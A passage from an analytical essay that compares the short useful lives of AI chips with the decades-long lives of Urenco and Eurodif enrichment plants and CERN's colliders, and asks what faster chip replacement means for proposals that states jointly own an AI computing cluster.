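# Short-lived AI chips and long-lived enrichment plants and colliders: what equipment lifetimes mean for joint ownership

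## Why equipment lifetime matters to shared ownership

A consortium is a body through which several states, or companies acting for them, own and run a facility together. European governments have used consortia for equipment that one country could not afford, or that its neighbours did not want it to control alone. The best-known cases are two uranium enrichment companies, Urenco and Eurodif, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each kept its main machines running for decades.

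Several groups of researchers now propose that states own a large AI computing cluster in a similar way, and they often cite CERN as the precedent. The main equipment in such a cluster is AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Owners usually write these chips off over three to six years, so an AI consortium would have to replace its most expensive equipment several times within the working life of one enrichment plant. Even if an agreement between states holds through one big purchase, it may break down over repeated ones.

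### Urenco, Eurodif and CERN

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a chain reaction going in most reactors. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need. The operator turns the uranium into a gas and separates the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. In a gas centrifuge, a fast rotor pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. In gaseous diffusion, an older method, pumps force the gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. A single centrifuge or barrier enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe the output of each into the next, in a linked group called a cascade.

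The industry measures enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. The number of SWU required depends on how much uranium goes in and how far the plant separates it into enriched and depleted streams. Making one kilogram of 4 per cent fuel from about eight kilograms of natural uranium takes roughly six SWU. A plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can deliver in a year, and a large reactor needs somewhat more than 100,000 a year. Governments care so much about who controls an enrichment plant because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons material, at around 90 per cent uranium-235, if the operator rearranges the piping or feeds the product through again.

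Urenco grew out of a treaty that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed at Almelo in 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third. Urenco runs centrifuge plants in its three founding countries and in New Mexico. Power companies around the world buy enrichment from it, typically supplying their own uranium and paying for the work of enriching it.

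Eurodif, Urenco's French-led rival, began in 1973 with French, Belgian, Italian, Spanish and Swedish partners. Sweden soon left, and Iran bought an indirect share in 1975. Unlike Urenco, which spread its plants among its founders, Eurodif built a single gaseous diffusion plant at Tricastin in southern France. That made France the host state, the member on whose territory the shared facility stands. The plant could deliver 10.8 million SWU a year, enough for about 90 to 100 large reactors. Partners were entitled to output in proportion to their shares, but France did not share the diffusion technology with them.

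CERN builds and operates particle accelerators, and sells no such product. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and its membership has since roughly doubled. Members pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The largest accelerator is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which beams of protons collide. Physicists from universities around the world build the detectors and analyse the results.

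### What an AI cluster consists of

An AI cluster is one or more data centres whose chips are linked closely enough to work on the same model. It also needs a very fast network, a building with heavy cooling, and about as much power as a town. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, has the most detailed public price list for a shared cluster. It was published by the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. The report prices 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which holds two AI chips, on at most five campuses. The computing equipment alone would draw 470 megawatts.

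| Item | Estimated cost over three years | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | Quickly, as better generations arrive |
| Network between chips | €5 billion | Mostly along with the chips |
| Buildings, cooling, on-site power equipment | €6.5 billion | Slowly |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | Running cost |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | Running cost |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Running cost |

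The costs come from Juijn and colleagues; the last column is a rough guide. Much of the network fits only one generation of chips, so an owner who replaces the chips will usually replace most of the network too. Buildings and grid connections can serve several generations, although newer chips tend to run hotter, so an old hall may need new cooling. On these figures, about €18 billion of the €24.5 billion in physical assets is in parts that age quickly. The cascades are also the expensive part of a centrifuge plant, but they are built to last.

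### Who proposes a shared cluster

Juijn and colleagues wanted the European Union to buy this cluster to develop trustworthy AI, and estimated the total cost at €30–35 billion over three years. A 2025 follow-up, the International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, proposes a structure for the institution. The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area states, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of national representatives would control strategy and leave daily decisions to the management.

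The earlier budget has no line for replacement chips. The follow-up briefly calls for long-term funding because of "AI chips' four-year average lifespan" and acknowledges that the first €35 billion cannot keep the institution going indefinitely. It cites CERN as a model, whose members, it says, commit to at least seven years of funding. It gives no sum for the second set of chips and no procedure for agreeing on one.

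Replacing €18 billion of chips and network every four years at the same price would cost €4.5 billion a year, nearly twice what the estimate allows each year for staff, energy and other operations combined. The calculation is crude, since the members might pay less for the same computing power or decide that they need a much bigger cluster. But a three-year budget ends before the first chips are four years old, so the founding agreement would cover none of the replacement cost.

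*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader coalition, in which "AI bridge powers" would pool computing power, researchers and data across a few core facilities. These are countries that have real strengths in AI but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. The paper's 29 authors include researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and staff of the Paris Peace Forum. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the case, compares training a model to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many people read the book, so it makes sense to share that cost. But a book only has to be written once, while a partnership that wants its next model to be near the best in the world will need newer chips, and more of them.

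Abecassis and colleagues do not discuss how long chips last or who pays for the next set. The closest they come is saying that much more investment is probably necessary "to keep up with the moving frontier". In their projection, the leading cluster's hardware costs $3 billion in 2025 and $20.6 billion in 2028, almost seven times as much. They warn that the method behind such figures is unreliable and that the figures describe single clusters, not annual budgets. Even if the true growth were half as fast, a consortium that matched the leader once would soon have to decide whether to do it again.

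They also count on capacity that has come more slowly than they expected. In November 2025 they wrote that five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, would be delivering by 2027. By July 2026 the plan had grown to seven sites and €10 billion of EU money, but companies could only then bid for the contracts (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, Associated Press).

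Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the most detailed proposal for replacing chips. The paper describes an American-led partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. The closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different amounts for different levels of access. The partnership's clusters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The partners would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance because other buyers would already have taken the current one. If the pilot went well, they would buy the following generation and build a new cluster. On current trends, they would face that decision "roughly every one to two years". They could sell the older chips or pass them on to licensed companies and agencies in the member states.

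Belfield builds the refresh, the replacement of most of a cluster's chips with newer ones, into the plan and counts it as an advantage because partners can start small and build trust before they commit more. Belfield compares this to CERN, which also grew by deciding on one machine at a time, but warns that CERN's work has far less military significance than advanced AI. Belfield also likens a shared cluster to a central enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations under inspection, with trained models in place of the fuel. This second analogy is about controlling the product and doesn't account for the difference in equipment lifetime, since the enrichment plant would still be there, much the same, twenty years later.

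Governments have so far started a smaller project. On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced a joint European AI initiative in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), seven countries are behind the laboratory, which combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start in the second quarter of 2027. That funding would pay for only a small fraction of the cluster that Juijn and colleagues priced. Europe already has a shared computing body, EuroHPC, which runs a network of supercomputers. Canada is now joining it, as TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* reported in October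 2026.

### How sharing is supposed to restrain a member

Cost is one reason to share a cluster. The other is that a shared facility should be harder for any one party to use for its own ends, such as making weapons material or secretly training a dangerous AI model. Sharing might have this effect in two ways, and equipment lifetime affects each differently.

One route is consent, because if the members must agree before the facility does anything important, none of them can act alone. Even a weaker rule that members must be told about decisions helps, because it gives them a chance to object. Belfield argues that a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. A leader who wanted to surprise a rival would first have to persuade allies and companies to go along. Abecassis and colleagues similarly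 argue that members with different interests will find it hard to agree to withhold a technology that a single state could easily keep to itself.

Accounts differ on how much say the members would have. The International Center for Future Generations would give their board final control. Belfield thinks it more likely that the United States would make the decisions and merely notify or consult its allies, since any voting rule risks either deadlock or the Americans being outvoted. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. The allies' protection would be their freedom to leave and take valuable things with them, such as money or a place in the chip supply chain.

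This is the other route, which works through what each party stands to lose. Economists use the word "hostage" for something valuable that a party will lose if it breaks its promise, which makes the promise believable. A partner in Eurodif had money tied up in Tricastin and a claim to the fuel produced there. The hostage matters most for the host state, because its police and soldiers guard the gate and a voting rule would not physically stop it from taking over the building. It has to believe that it would be worse off if it did.

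When equipment is short-lived, partners may have to agree on terms again each time they replace it. The founders of a plant that runs for thirty years settle most of the money, the shares and the site at the outset, so a member that later regrets the terms has few chances to block anything. Members of an AI consortium would have to find billions again every few years, and anyone whose agreement was necessary could ask for something in return. That could include outsiders, since Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that computing power in practice means American chips. Frequent decisions might make the host keep its commitments, because it would regularly need its partners' approval, but they might equally produce a deadlock while the cluster went out of date. Belfield argues for buying in stages and stresses the trust that partners can build along the way, but says much less about what happens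 to the existing cluster if they reject the next stage.

A member's stake in a cluster may not work as a hostage, because it loses value as the chips age. A member that meant to break its word could wait until it had little left to lose. Juijn and colleagues suggest that if the project failed, Europe could recover most of the infrastructure spending by renting the chips out, but that would depend heavily on how old the chips were. Aging also reduces what a host could gain by seizing the cluster. A host that seized it after four years would get old chips, and would have to buy the next set without its partners' money and perhaps without their help in obtaining it. The members might then keep their promises because they want to buy the next chips together.

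## How long an AI chip lasts

By accounting convention, owners usually write off AI chips over three to six years. The chips can run for longer, but they can stop being useful for training leading models much sooner. Estimates of how often a consortium would have to buy new chips therefore depend on which kind of lifetime is used, and the four kinds below range from under one year to about nine.

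| Measure | When it ends | Rough length for a leading AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Physical life | The chip fails too often to be worth running | Seven to nine years for older models, unknown for newer ones |
| Accounting life | The owner has charged the whole purchase cost to its accounts | Five or six years at the large cloud companies |
| Economic life | The chip earns less than it costs to run, or less than a replacement would earn in its place | Three years to more than six, depending on rents |
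| Competitive life | The cluster is too small or slow to train models near the best in the world | Nine months to two and a half years |

Most of the evidence concerns Nvidia's data-centre chips: the P100 (2016), V100 (2017), A100 (2020) and H100 (2022), followed by the B200 and B300. The GB200 superchips that Juijn and colleagues priced for Europe belong to the B200's generation, which Nvidia calls Blackwell.

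### Physical life

The most often quoted failure figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the project, lists 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 47 were planned, for jobs such as firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and the chips' high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, caused another 72, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. At that rate, there would be about nine chip or memory faults a year for every hundred chips, which has led some people to say that 9 per cent of H100s die each year.

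A stoppage does not mean that a chip has died. In a training run, all the chips work on one model in step and constantly exchange results, so when one fails, the others have to wait. Software then removes the faulty server, loads the last saved copy of the model and restarts the run. The faulty chip often works again after a reset. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days.

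Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, counted errors and replacements separately on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that researchers across the United States share. They followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, which can interrupt a job or require an engineer, and the operators replaced four chips. The H100s had 1,821, and the operators replaced two chips. Based on total time in service, the annual replacement rate was 0.36 per cent for A100s and 0.82 per cent for H100s.

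Errors far outnumber replacements partly because the chips can repair their own memory. Each has 512 spare rows. When a row develops an error that the chip cannot correct, the software marks it, and at the next reset the hardware replaces it with a spare. The chip needs replacing only if the repairs keep failing. The H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as Delta's A100s but the same number of spare rows, and its uncorrectable memory errors were about three times as frequent per chip. Eight repairs failed on the H100s and none on the A100s. The newer H100 could therefore have a shorter physical life than the A100, even though its other parts were more reliable.

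Delta's replacement rates are still the best published evidence, but they are limited. Only two H100s were replaced, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 3 per cent a year. The chips also ran under mild conditions. They were busy 51 per cent (A100) and 41 per cent (H100) of the time, and liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C. Most importantly, the count stopped after two and a half years. Hardware failures tend to follow a "bathtub" curve, in which weak parts fail early, the rate drops and stays low for some years, and then it climbs as the remaining parts wear out. Cui and colleagues' data cover the first drop and the flat stretch, but stop before the climb that marks the end of physical life.

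Other operators have reported worse figures. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, notes that IBM encountered hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the faults needed repair by the vendor. Some of the difference probably comes from what each operator counts, since a broken power supply is also a hardware failure, but the server returns to service once it is repaired. Operators also get better at handling faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a more recent training job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight chips to a server. Faulty processors, previously the top cause, accounted for only 7.4 per cent of interruptions because engineers had learned to isolate them quickly. The hardest faults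 to find were in machines that kept running but produced wrong numbers. Numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, all from seven servers, and some took days to diagnose.

Failures cost money even when every chip survives, because the owner needs spare machines. Cui and colleagues estimate that keeping a large job available 99.9 per cent of the time on hardware like Delta's would take 5 per cent more servers than the job uses.

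AI chips can physically fail within a few years. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran 18,688 Nvidia chips between 2012 and 2019. They lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that bases its depreciation rate on them. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links the two main types of failure, which often forced the operators to replace the unit, to bad resistors on the circuit boards. A consortium that bought hundreds of thousands of identical chips in one order would take the same risk, because a bad component used in every unit could shorten the life of all of them.

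Oak Ridge did much better with its next generation of chips. It ran nearly 28,000 V100s at over 80 per cent utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4 per cent ever had a memory error that the chip could detect but not correct, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), an investment newsletter. Zeoli also lists the ages at which cloud companies stopped renting out old chips. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, about nine years after launch by Zeoli's count, and Microsoft's Azure had retired the V100 a year earlier, at eight years. Both dropped the older K80 at about seven years. The chips still worked in all of these cases. Nvidia had ended support for the V100's generation in new versions of its programming software a month before Azure retired it, and chips may be retired more often because they lose software support than because the hardware fails.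 These ages are for the last chips of each model in service, though, and the cloud companies may have switched off most of the others much earlier.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, estimated that AI chips typically stay in a commercial data centre for about three years, which is also when warranties tend to expire. They showed that discarded chips still had useful life left by running modern language models for a year on a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s. They tested each chip before installing it and kept an extra 10 per cent as spares.

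Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, is the closest comparison for a publicly owned cluster. Its operators use AI chips intensively for five or six years, keeping them busy 85 to 94 per cent of the time, and then move them to lighter work for several more years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which reports these practices, assumes that the computing equipment lasts ten years in total, the cooling system 20 and the power supply 25. On those figures, one building would outlast two sets of chips even if the owner ran each set until it was nearly worn out.

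Physical failure would therefore not force a consortium to replace its chips within six years, unless they failed unusually often, as Titan's did. This conclusion is more certain for the A100 than for later models, because the oldest H100s are only about four years old, and the B200 and B300 have more memory and run hotter.

### Accounting life

An owner that buys a chip for $40,000 usually spreads the cost over the chip's expected useful life, a process called depreciation. The annual expense is $10,000 if that life is four years and $5,000 if it is eight. Assuming a longer life makes the reported annual profit higher, although the company paid the same price for the chip. Juijn and colleagues priced a cluster with €18 billion of chips and network equipment. The annual expense for that equipment would be €6 billion with a three-year life and €3 billion with a six-year life.

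The large cloud companies used to depreciate their servers over three or four years. Between 2020 and 2024 they lengthened this period, in most cases more than once, and five or six years is now normal (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. It also took charges of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. But in the same few weeks Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years, which considerably reduced its depreciation for 2025.

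Little seems to have changed since. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices* still gave Meta's figure as five and a half years in September 2026. According to Tully's *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the latest annual shareholder letter that the company's chips, servers and network gear last five to six years.

Michael Burry, an investor who became famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that these lives are far too long. He said that companies really replace AI hardware every two to three years, and that claiming longer lives would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He called the practice one of the more common frauds of modern times. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have found that the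 chips last and stay in use that long, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Google's head of infrastructure had already said that the company's own AI chips were still fully used at seven and eight years old.

Burry's case for fraud is weak. Accounting rules define useful life as how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can properly give different lives to the same chip. Cooper adds that an owner who plans to sell after three years should deduct the expected sale price before spreading the cost, which narrows the difference in yearly depreciation between a short life and a long one. A company that overestimates an asset's life also has to record the loss later, as Amazon did when it had to write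 off equipment early and explain why.

The replies don't fully address the separate question of whether two to three years is the right economic figure. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that old chips that still work do not prove that the accounting is right or that the money was well spent. A chip can run at full capacity and earn very little. But Burry relies heavily on how often better chips come out, and owners of old chips have so far kept finding customers.

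For partners in a consortium, the pattern of depreciation may matter more than its length. Nearly all the cloud companies use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year. Zeoli argues that an AI chip earns most of its money early, and that the sum-of-the-years'-digits method would fit it better. Over six years, this method charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. After two years, €18 billion of equipment would have a book value of €12 billion under the straight-line method and about €8.6 billion under the other. If the founding agreement let a member leave and take its share at book value, a member with a tenth of the shares would receive about €340 million more under the straight-line method, which the remaining members would have to pay. The founders would do well to agree on the method in advance.

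### Economic life

A chip's economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to run, or sooner if a new chip in its place would earn enough extra to justify its price. Both conditions depend on rents, which have varied a good deal.

An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. Zeoli tracks the price after that using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The spot price, for hire at short notice, fell to $4.77 by the middle of 2024 and $3.60 by early 2025. One-year contracts, which are cheaper, reached their low of $1.70 in October 2025. The $8 and $1.70 figures are not directly comparable, because the first reflects the 2023 shortage and the second requires a one-year commitment. But rents had clearly fallen by more than half in two years, roughly what one would expect from Burry's argument.

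Rental prices then rose. By March 2026 one-year contracts were at $2.35, up 38 per cent in five months, and in mid-September the spot price was $2.75. On 28 November it was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which also gives $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. These are "implied" prices and should be treated with caution. In August the B200 had been renting for about $5.50 to $5.80, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*, and part of the jump since then could come from a difference in method. Even the prices people actually pay are hard to compare because the market has no published reference rates, standard contracts or shared record of transactions, according to Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?*, a newsletter for buyers.

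At current rents, old chips earn much more than they cost to run. Amazon rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour when it was new in 2020. Six years later the going rate is between $1.02 and $1.58, about three times the roughly $0.40 an hour that electricity and space cost. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that runs until 2029, when the model will be nine years old.

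Two calculations of whether an H100 is a good purchase give very different results. Zeoli assumes a chip bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70 per cent of the time. After running costs, it makes $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. If rents stayed at $2.35 an hour, it would make about $12,000 in each of the next three. Within two years, the owner recovers the purchase price and earns about half of the six-year total. Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, whose work Tully describes, finds that an H100 makes $36,000 in its second year but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. He concludes that the economic life of AI hardware is about three years.

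Much of the disagreement is about which costs to count. For each year, Brightman counts part of the purchase price and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Zeoli counts only the cash cost of keeping the chip running. Brightman's approach is better for deciding whether to buy a chip. For someone who already owns one, the purchase price has been spent, and the only question is whether next year's rent will exceed next year's bills. A four-year-old H100 could fail Brightman's test and pass Zeoli's, and its owner would be right to keep it, even while regretting the purchase. Rents also matter, and in 2026 they have been higher than they would have been if they had kept falling.

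The second test, whether to replace, is harder for old chips to pass when power is short. Brightman stresses that each new generation does much more work per watt, and that the cloud companies cannot get as much electricity as they want. Suppose a full hall has no spare power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000, so seven new chips could replace ten old ones. The new chips would cost $525,000, at the $75,000 each that Cao and colleagues derive from the price of a full system. The owner could recover $185,000 by selling the old chips at $18,500 each, the used price Cao and colleagues report. If the chips were rented out 70 per cent of the time at the November rents, the seven B200s would earn about $228,000 a year more than the ten H100s, and the swap would pay for itself in a year and a half. At the August and September rents, the gain would be only about $74,000 a year,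 and the swap would take more than four and a half years to pay for itself. Whether the H100's economic life is over or has years to run therefore depends on a rental price that may have changed by two-thirds in three months.

#### Used chips that cost more than new ones

A used chip's price should reflect what buyers expect it to earn over the rest of its life. In September 2026 the data firm Silicon Data reported that used B200s were selling for 158 per cent of their original launch price about a year after shipping (金融界, *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%*, 2026). It also reported that A100s and H100s were worth far more than straight-line depreciation over three or five years would suggest. Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, has an interest in this market as the head of Compute Exchange, which opened a marketplace for used AI chips in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary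 market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). But a separate index from Barkr, which tracks resale prices and adjusts for the mix of models sold, also rose, from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118 in March 2026.

Older chips show where this can lead. Cao and colleagues collected listings from eBay and found the V100 down from $10,000 at launch to $60 by March 2026, and the basic A100 down from $12,000 to $1,900. They fitted each set of prices to a curve of the form

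P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β)

where P₀ is the launch price, t the chip's age in months, τ sets the timescale and β the shape. If β were 1, the chip would lose the same percentage every year. For the V100 they found β = 2.43 and τ = 48.3 months, which means that the losses speed up with age. The curve puts a V100 at 61 per cent of its launch price after three years, 18 per cent after five and under 1 per cent after eight. The A100's β is higher still, at 4.66, so its price holds up for longer and then drops more steeply. The listings begin only three or four years after launch, when the big data centres started to clear the chips out, so the early part of each curve is guesswork.

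Prices for any one model also vary widely. Elsewhere, the same paper lists an A100 at $5,800, and IntuitionLabs found refurbished ones at $7,800. Prices depend on memory size, warranty and condition, and some of the published prices are sellers' quotes that nobody may have paid. Old chips are also worth more where buyers cannot get new ones. In June 2026, five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026).

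That is also the simplest explanation for the 158 per cent. Nvidia's customers paid the launch price if they could get an order in. A company that needs computing power this month will pay more for a used B200 that a seller can deliver now. Demand jumped in 2026 as companies put AI agents to work on long tasks that use a lot of computing. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $44 billion within the year, and that its gross margin on running models rose from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent. AI companies with margins like that can afford to bid up chip rents. Better software also helped raise rents by getting more output from the same chip, which made each hour on it more valuable.

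The high prices may not last. More chips could reach the market, which EconoTimes suggests as a possible reason for the 5.7 per cent fall in the B300's implied rent in one week. Demand could grow more slowly than buyers expect, or AI companies could run short of money for rent. A more efficient chip could also make older ones uneconomic in data centres where power is limited. Rents could fall again even without a slump in AI, since they fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025 while AI companies were still growing fast. Lenders seem to be allowing for this, as loans secured on AI chips typically run for three to five years.

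### Competitive life

A chip's competitive life depends on what everyone else is buying, because even a fully working cluster becomes less competitive each time a rival switches on a bigger one. Competitive life matters to a consortium whose members want to stay at the frontier or have a say in what happens there.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, quarterly sales would be about 6 times as large after two years, 16 times after three, 39 times after four and 98 times after five. If the consortium's first purchase equalled a tenth of the AI computing power sold worldwide in that quarter, the same cluster would equal about a thousandth of a quarter's sales five years later.

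Growth may well slow. Epoch estimates that it was roughly sixfold a year in 2023, and no market can keep multiplying by 2.5 every year for long. But even if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the cluster's relative size would shrink almost eightfold in five years, enough to leave a leading cluster well behind.

How long the consortium's chips remain useful depends on how far behind the leader is too far. If the consortium starts level with the world's largest cluster and the leader's cluster grows as fast as the market, the consortium would have half the leader's computing power after about nine months, a quarter after a year and a half, and a tenth after two and a half years. If it started with half the leader's power, it would fall to a tenth in less than two years. Most analysts would probably say that a tenth is too little to train a model near the best, at least with similar methods.

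The calculation's weak point is that the largest training clusters could grow more slowly or more quickly than the total market. Chip sales are spread across many buyers, who use much of the computing power to run models for customers. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading cluster's hardware will rise almost sevenfold between 2025 and 2028, or a little under twofold a year. Its computing power should grow faster than that, since newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. This growth is at least in the same range as Epoch's figure. Better training methods could also let an old cluster produce much better models than it could when it was new. That would help a consortium keep improving in absolute terms, but its rivals would use the same methods on more chips.

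Buying the same number of new chips every few years would not solve this. Computing power grows partly because chips get faster, and the new chips would keep up with that. But it also grows because companies buy more chips, and the members could match that only by spending more each time. If they decided not to, a shared cluster could still run models for its members' public services, support university research or test other companies' models for safety. For those uses, the relevant economic life is six years or more, but proposals that aim at the frontier cannot count on chips lasting that long.

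A cluster's resale value can rise while its strategic standing falls, as happened in 2026. On Silicon Data's figures, a consortium that had bought B200s at the launch price could have sold them about a year later for a profit of more than 50 per cent. Over a year of growth at Epoch's rate, the same chips' computing power would have fallen by 60 per cent relative to the amount sold in a quarter. The shortage that raised the price of the old chips would also have made new ones more expensive and harder to get, so the members' accounts could have looked healthiest when the cluster was most difficult to replace.

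## How long enrichment plants and colliders last

Urenco has enriched uranium at Almelo, in the eastern Netherlands, since 1973. It has since closed and cleared the first three plants on the site. Two are left, and the one that opened in 2000 provides more than 80 per cent of the capacity, according to Urenco's *Nederland*. So machines no more than 26 years old provide most of the capacity at a 53-year-old site.

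An AI cluster's buildings would also outlast its chips, so it is fairer to compare the machines than the sites. Judged by their machines, enrichment plants and colliders are less durable than their reputation suggests, but most of those machines still last several times as long as AI chips.

### Centrifuges that outlived expectations

When Urenco installed its first centrifuges, it expected them to run for ten years. The oldest ones at Capenhurst, its site in north-west England, ran for 34 years, from 1982 to 2016, the site's chief nuclear officer, Mike Peers, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. That is probably close to a record rather than an average, since Peers was talking about the oldest machines on the site.

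Centrifuge failures follow the same bathtub curve as chip failures, but the middle period, when few fail, lasts much longer. Peers says that Urenco sees almost no failures in its newer models, too few to suggest that they are near the end of their lives. Urenco used operating data to add five years to the expected life of some centrifuge types from 1 January 2024 and left the other types unchanged, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025*.

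A failed centrifuge also does little harm, whereas a single faulty chip can halt a whole training run. Each stage of a cascade has many centrifuges working side by side, so when one stops, the gas passes through the others and the operator can leave the failed machine in place. If one machine in fifty fails, the plant loses roughly 2 per cent of its output, and the customer's fuel is the same as before. Urenco waits to replace machines until enough have failed that the work is worthwhile.

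Old machines do go out of service, though. Urenco's total capacity fell from 17.3 million to 17.2 million SWU a year in 2025, even though it started three new cascades in New Mexico. The accounts contain no explanation for the fall, and rounding could be responsible for part of it, but it fits Peers's description of small, steady losses.

Removing a centrifuge is expensive. The inside is contaminated with uranium and the design is secret, so the owner cannot sell it on the open market. Urenco has to store its old machines, take them apart on dedicated dismantling lines and decontaminate the pieces. It hopes to reuse the outer casings, even where that costs more than the alternatives. An H100's owner could sell it and put the money towards a newer chip, but the owner of a working centrifuge would have to pay for its disposal, which is a good reason to keep it running.

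Owners have also had less to gain from replacing centrifuges. Peers estimates that centrifuges have improved by about a factor of ten since Urenco began using them more than fifty years ago, or less than 5 per cent a year. Nvidia's B200 is only four or five years newer than the A100 but rents for between three and a half and nine times as much, depending on which 2026 prices are used. Rent is an imperfect measure of performance, but the gap is far too large for that to change the comparison. Skipping a generation of chips may therefore leave an owner with equipment that earns a small fraction of what a new chip would, a much larger loss than the efficiency a centrifuge owner gives up by skipping one.

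The rest of an enrichment plant also needs upkeep. The 1982 plant at Capenhurst is still running, ten years after Urenco shut down its oldest centrifuges. In 2024 the company completed a long outage to upgrade the plant's auxiliary and safety systems. Pumps, pipework and electrical equipment can be renewed in stages while the building and many of the centrifuges stay in place.

Newer sites may not match Capenhurst's 34 years. Urenco's plant at Eunice, New Mexico, began enriching uranium in 2010, and the company plans to start refurbishing its existing cascades in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *More new capacity online at US uranium enrichment plant*. The oldest centrifuges will then be about 17 years old. Urenco is already building a store for the machines it removes. If it replaces only failed centrifuges, the others could run for decades more, but if it replaces whole cascades,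 many of Eunice's centrifuges will have lasted about half as long as Capenhurst's oldest.

Urenco also plans a new plant at Eunice. Construction would begin in 2029, the first cascades would start in 2032, and the last would be installed in 2036. In those seven years, an AI consortium that replaced its chips every four years would go through nearly two sets.

### What Urenco's accounts imply

Urenco spreads the cost of plant and machinery over 2 to 60 years, and the cost of buildings over 12 to 40. For computer equipment it uses three to five years, about the same as the cloud companies use for AI chips. So a company that runs centrifuges for decades still expects to replace its computers within a few years. But computers and office fittings together make up only 1.5 per cent of the original cost of Urenco's property and equipment, whereas chips and network make up 73 per cent of the physical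 assets in the cluster that Juijn and colleagues priced.

A range of 2 to 60 years says little about a typical machine, but the accounts allow a rough average. In 2025 Urenco charged €313.1 million of depreciation on plant and machinery that had originally cost €8,306.5 million:

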